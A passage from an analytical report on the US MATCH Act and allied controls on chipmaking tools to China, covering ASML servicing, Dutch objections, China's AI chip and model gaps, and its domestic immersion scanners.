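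The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22 (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). It used the substitute as its base text and adopted a further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote. In July, supporters got the bill into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* lists two companion measures, one restricting sales of advanced AI chips and the other requiring ways to detect chip smuggling. In August, three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures in the final defense bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

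On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and that Congress was expected to release the defense package within days. As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Recent reports describe a 150-day deadline, which matches the Senate bill rather than the House substitute, but negotiators could still change it.

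### The dispute over servicing

Chinese fabs already own enough immersion scanners for Huawei's current production. To reduce that production, the United States and its allies would have to make the installed machines less useful. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, nevertheless argued for the bill by saying, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips".

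Scanners need regular maintenance, and some parts, such as the discharge chamber in the laser, wear out and need replacement. AEI argues that ASML's servicing keeps Chinese fabs running and should therefore be restricted. A loss of support would probably affect the most advanced chips first, because overlay errors that an ordinary chip can tolerate would ruin the 32.5 nm wiring in SMIC's N+3 process.

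In November 2026, a lithography engineer writing under the pseudonym LithoWar, whose credentials readers cannot check, argued the opposite. LithoWar claimed that ASML's withdrawal would hand some 350 machines, and the data they produce, to Chinese toolmakers. Chinese fabs can already open their scanners, but doing so risks an expensive machine and their relationship with ASML. If ASML left, they would have much less to lose by letting a Chinese company study the machines.

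It is less clear how much the Chinese company would learn. China has had immersion scanners for years, so access to the hardware would add little. But maintaining hundreds of scanners in working fabs would give its engineers the practical know-how that Khan thought China lacked. LithoWar's argument is therefore more convincing about maintenance experience than about hardware.

The number of machines also matters for AEI's argument. If Huawei needs 250,000 wafers a year, each wafer takes 160 passes and scanners run at half their assumed speed, about 33 scanners would be enough, roughly a tenth of LithoWar's 350. Chinese fabs could concentrate their best engineers on those machines and take spare parts from the others. But not every scanner is precise enough for the finest layers, and parts that wear out would eventually run short everywhere, so this would only delay the problem. Nobody has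 published a good estimate of how long the delay would be.

Specialists who endorsed the bill in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) include Ryan Fedasiuk, a co-author of the AEI report; Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations; and Saif Khan, who did much of the original chokepoint analysis. But ASML says the bill would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML knows its machines better than any outside analyst, but it earns money from selling and servicing them.

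Letting ASML continue to service only fabs that make ordinary chips would avoid part of LithoWar's objection. ASML would still have staff near many of the machines, and those fabs would have a reason to keep Chinese toolmakers out. The House substitute leaves some room for this, but the Senate bill's countrywide policy of denial would end support for immersion machines at almost every Chinese-owned fab. The drawback is that a fab making ordinary chips could pass parts or expertise to one making AI chips.

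### The allies' objection

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly because it would let Washington decide Dutch export policy. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on November 25 that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should negotiate controls rather than have them imposed. In early December, the Dutch parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

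China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

When the sponsors announced the bill in April, Senator Pete Ricketts' office said that American controls were stricter than those of allies, so foreign companies were filling orders that American companies had to refuse. It also said the bill puts diplomacy first and extends US controls only if allies fail to make progress by the deadline. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, called that sequence "a prudent strategy". 葉 reports that Ricketts has not softened his position since the Dutch objected.

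This answers the complaint that the United States would not consult its allies, but not the complaint about who decides. An ally that negotiated for 150 days and still disagreed would face the same controls as one that refused to talk. McGuire's own evidence helps explain the resistance. He notes that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China but only the third-largest American one, so the same rules would not cost both countries equally.

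The practical disagreement is narrower than the argument over sovereignty. ASML already needs a Dutch license to sell its current immersion machines to China. The Dutch government has not accepted a duty to refuse nearly all of those licenses, including for fabs that make ordinary chips, or to stop ASML from servicing machines it sold legally. Commerce and the State Department would have to negotiate those points if the bill passed, but a senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House had described the bill only as an initiative of Congress.

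## Whether the controls work, and how the chokepoint could be lost

The case for controlling chipmaking tools is that with fewer advanced tools, China should make fewer and weaker AI chips, and with less compute, its AI developers should fall behind. The ban on EUV has clearly made Chinese chips worse, but nobody has shown how much the controls on tools hold back Chinese AI models.

### Which tools reached China

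China bought far more foreign equipment after the 2022 controls than before. In 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected sales data from five companies that sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking tools: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the five companies' revenue.

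Some of this was stockpiling ahead of expected rules. ASML's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, according to Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Many machines were probably still waiting for installation. The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) that China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 but only about 16 percent in the first half of 2026. That drop is consistent with earlier stockpiling, though fast growth in ASML's sales elsewhere may explain part of it.

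The House Select Committee also found that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. ASML sold 129 of them that year, so at least 65 went to China, which rules out the low estimate of 53.

Most of these purchases were legal, partly because a new company can buy tools that a listed one can't. The chipmakers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the committee links to Huawei, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The United States did not list them until December 2024.

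Components are another gap in the controls. Allen says Chinese toolmakers can no longer legally buy American parts, but ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that China's new immersion scanner still contains critical parts from Japan. The committee recommended restricting exports of important components as well as whole tools.

The most serious alleged leak is of an EUV machine. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives in June 2026 that Washington believed one could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one, and that nobody could move and run a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing without ASML knowing. American officials gave no public evidence.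 ASML has an interest in denying the allegation, but the need for servicing makes it hard to believe that a Chinese fab is using an EUV machine for production. That argument is less persuasive against the possibility that engineers took a machine apart to study it, or against the officials' further allegation that EUV-related equipment was shipped to China.

### The effect on AI chips

EUV is the clearest evidence that the controls work. The Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to China in 2019 at American urging, and SMIC still relies on quadruple patterning instead.

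Estimates of how far China trails in AI chips depend heavily on the figure used for Huawei's output. The House Select Committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies would produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States. Huawei's output would then be about 1.4 percent of the American total, or 5.7 percent using Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascend chips.

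These percentages treat all chips as equal, but the committee says Nvidia's Blackwell chips have roughly two to four times the performance of the Ascend 910C. If every American chip were a Blackwell, 800,000 Ascends would provide 1.4 to 2.9 percent as much compute as the American chips. AEI estimates that China has 1 to 2 percent as much AI chip capacity as the US-led total, which overlaps with this range.

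The controls on tools are only one cause of this gap. Chinese fabs were already behind in 2019, and Huawei later lost access to TSMC and is now short of high-bandwidth memory. The committee's more direct evidence is that China's capacity for advanced logic chips, most of it at SMIC, had expanded little since 2020. That finding dates from 2025 and may not hold for long, since SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2026.

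### The effect on AI models

The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best publicly available closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

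Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so Kimi's lag in practical use may be longer than three months. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

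Even so, a lag of several months looks short given that Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia. Nathan Lambert, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), called it surprising that closed developers' compute advantage had not given them a growing lead. One likely reason is that a benchmark score depends on the compute behind a single model, and a country with few chips can concentrate them on its best developers.

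A compute shortage may do more to limit how many people can use a model. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A shortage also leaves researchers fewer chips for experiments.

The lag is a poor test of the controls on tools for two further reasons. First, Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, whose supply doesn't depend on SMIC's equipment. Second, they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to reproduce some of an American model's abilities with less compute. If distillation accounts for much of Kimi's performance, the three-month lag understates how much the lack of compute would hold back a Chinese developer that didn't distill American models.

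### Where Chinese toolmakers have gained ground

Chinese toolmakers have gained the most market share in the simplest types of machine. CSET compared worldwide sales in 2019 and 2024, using data from TechInsights. Some of the 2019 shares below are the 2024 share minus the reported gain.

| Tool | Chinese share, 2019 | Chinese share, 2024 | Largest supplier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing simple chips | About 45% | 69% | China |
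| Removing photoresist with gas | About 18% | 35% | China and Japan, tied |
| Dry etching | About 2% | 11% | United States, 59% |
| Polishing | About 1% | About 9% | United States, 60% |
| Deposition, all types | 2% | 7% | United States, 61% |
| Deposition one atomic layer at a time | Under 1% | Under 1% | Not given |
| Lithography | Negligible | Little change | Netherlands, 79% |

The overall deposition figures hide a weakness in the most demanding work, as Chinese firms made no gain in atomic layer deposition. In lithography, their best result was 4 percent of the market for i-line machines, which print older chips. Market share lags behind technical progress because a toolmaker has to develop a machine and persuade fabs to accept it before it can sell any. The 2024 data therefore could not reflect the immersion scanners that Chinese firms were developing.

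### China's first immersion scanners

In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times identified the lead company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) gives planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

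Chinese developers had promised such a machine much earlier. In 2021 Khan and colleagues reported that it was expected in 2021 or 2022, so the first deliveries are about four years late. China's 2015 industrial plan had set a target of 2025.

A first machine is also a long way from reliable volume production. The manufacturer has to build many machines that perform alike and supply parts for them for years. Each fab has to check that its machine keeps its speed and alignment on a working production line. SMIC began testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng, one of the companies involved, in September 2025. According to ChinaTechNews, the new machines trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality, and delays at suppliers have limited output. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the present stage as a move towards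 "limited commercial deployment".

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027. If both sides meet their plans, Chinese output would rise from about 4 percent of ASML's in 2026 to about 12 percent in 2027. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would reach commercial scale in immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. Five machines are not commercial scale, although ChinaTechNews treats the July news as undermining that forecast. Twenty working machines in 2027 would be better evidence that the forecast is too late. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, still gives a later date, 2038, for a viable domestic scanner that can make 7 nm chips.

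Making AI chips takes far fewer scanners than supplying the whole chip industry. About 33 ASML machines running at half speed could process all the wafers Huawei needs in 2026, even under unfavorable assumptions. China plans to have built 25 scanners by the end of 2027. They will be slower and less precise than ASML's, and some will make memory or ordinary chips, but a few dozen good ones could weaken the controls long before China competes with ASML in the world market. Chinese fabs would still need other imports, including photoresist for immersion lithography. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of that market, according to James.

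China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype of an EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of it was made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away and names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's light source had reached about 250 watts by 2017. The light source is only one part of a scanner. China has a prototype EUV machine, but no known date for using one in production.

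### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking

Two CSIS reports disagree about the cause of these gains. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), argue that American controls drove Chinese fabs to replace American tools with Chinese, Japanese and European ones, and that the lost sales threaten American research budgets. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which both sell chipmaking equipment, funded the report. Allen, in a report funded by the RAND Corporation, argues that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway and that foreign toolmakers' sales there kept growing.

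They start from very different pictures of the Chinese market in 2023.

| Measure of Chinese toolmakers' position in China | Share, 2023 | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tools produced domestically | 40%, up from 21% in 2022 | Reinsch and colleagues |
| Tenders won, January to August | 47% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| Sales by value | 9.6% | Allen |
| Bernstein Research's estimate | 15% | Allen |
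| Domestic market share | 14%, up from 6% in 2020 | House Select Committee |

The higher figures probably count tools or contracts, so a cheap cleaning machine counts as much as a scanner costing tens of millions of dollars. Allen's figure measures spending and covers every customer operating in China, including foreign companies with less reason to buy Chinese tools, so it is the better guide to how much China still depends on imports. The higher figures are more useful for showing how quickly Chinese fabs switched to Chinese tools when they had a choice.

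Allen argues persuasively that China wanted its own chipmaking equipment industry before the main American controls. Its 2015 plan already set targets for domestic lithography, and the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China also came to dominate solar cell equipment without facing any export controls. But Allen accepts that the controls increased Chinese determination. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology in 2019, when it faced no significant controls but feared future ones, and more than 800 people worked on the removal full time.

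He also uses research spending to argue that the controls did not cause a boom. Spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew quickly before and after the controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He acknowledges that his data omit SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, but they also omit unlisted companies such as Yuliangsheng. His figures are therefore least informative about lithography, where a Chinese breakthrough would matter most.

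The timing of market gains partly supports Reinsch and colleagues. According to CSET, China's share of polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the October 2022 rules. Piotech, a deposition company, made nearly all its gains in chemical vapor deposition in the last two years of the data. These firms already had products to sell, so a sudden change in demand could help them quickly, whereas in lithography demand alone could not produce a working scanner.

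Sales also appear to have moved to other foreign suppliers. The House Select Committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as American controls tightened. But Japan's share of the worldwide market fell in both deposition and dry etching between 2019 and 2024.

The claim about research budgets has less support. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. Reinsch and colleagues reply that sales would have grown even more without the controls. That may be true, but it does not show that research spending fell. Allen's evidence is also limited, because stockpiling temporarily raised sales and could hide a later loss of customers.

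ASML has made statements that support both sides of the dispute. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in 2024 that worldwide demand for wafers drives the company's sales forecasts, wherever the fabs are. If so, losing the Chinese market would do little lasting damage to ASML's research budget. ASML has also warned that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking. Both claims could be true, but both serve ASML's interests, since the first reassures shareholders and the second protects sales to China. Chinese buyers' preference for domestic tools is better evidence for the second claim than ASML's warning is.

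The controls have probably sped up China's replacement of simpler foreign tools, for which Chinese alternatives were nearly ready. In lithography, they gave China more reason to build its own scanner but cut off some of the help its engineers needed, and the available data can't show which effect was larger. Removing the controls would restore that help, but China would still have reason to build its own scanner.

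### The risks of holding the chokepoint

The concentration that gives the allies leverage also makes their own AI chip supply vulnerable. TSMC depends on ASML for EUV scanners, and ASML depends on Zeiss for optics that no other company could supply. In its 2024 annual report, which the House Select Committee quotes, ASML warned that without Zeiss "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". A fire or cyberattack at Zeiss would delay new scanners. Those already in fabs would not stop immediately, but they could eventually be left without replacement optics.

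The United States could also lose some of its control over the chokepoint even if its allies kept theirs. An industry participant told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components and advertising its products as outside US jurisdiction. Allen reports that Chinese customers have asked suppliers to exclude American citizens and ship from outside the United States. The December 2024 rule on tools containing chips would stop toolmakers from avoiding US jurisdiction this way only if Washington ended the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands.

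China can retaliate by restricting exports of materials. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, its Commerce Ministry announced license requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with applications reviewed case by case if the goods were for advanced chips or chipmaking tools. ASML's scanners use rare-earth magnets in the motors that position wafers, so refusing licenses could eventually slow production of the scanners.

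As part of its trade truce with the United States, China suspended the October 2025 rules until November 10, 2026, and the ban on the three metals until November 27, 2026. Both are in force again as of December 5, 2026, unless Beijing extended the suspensions. The truce left in place the separate license requirement China imposed on seven rare earths in April 2025. Stockpiles can cover a short interruption, but replacing Chinese refining would take years.
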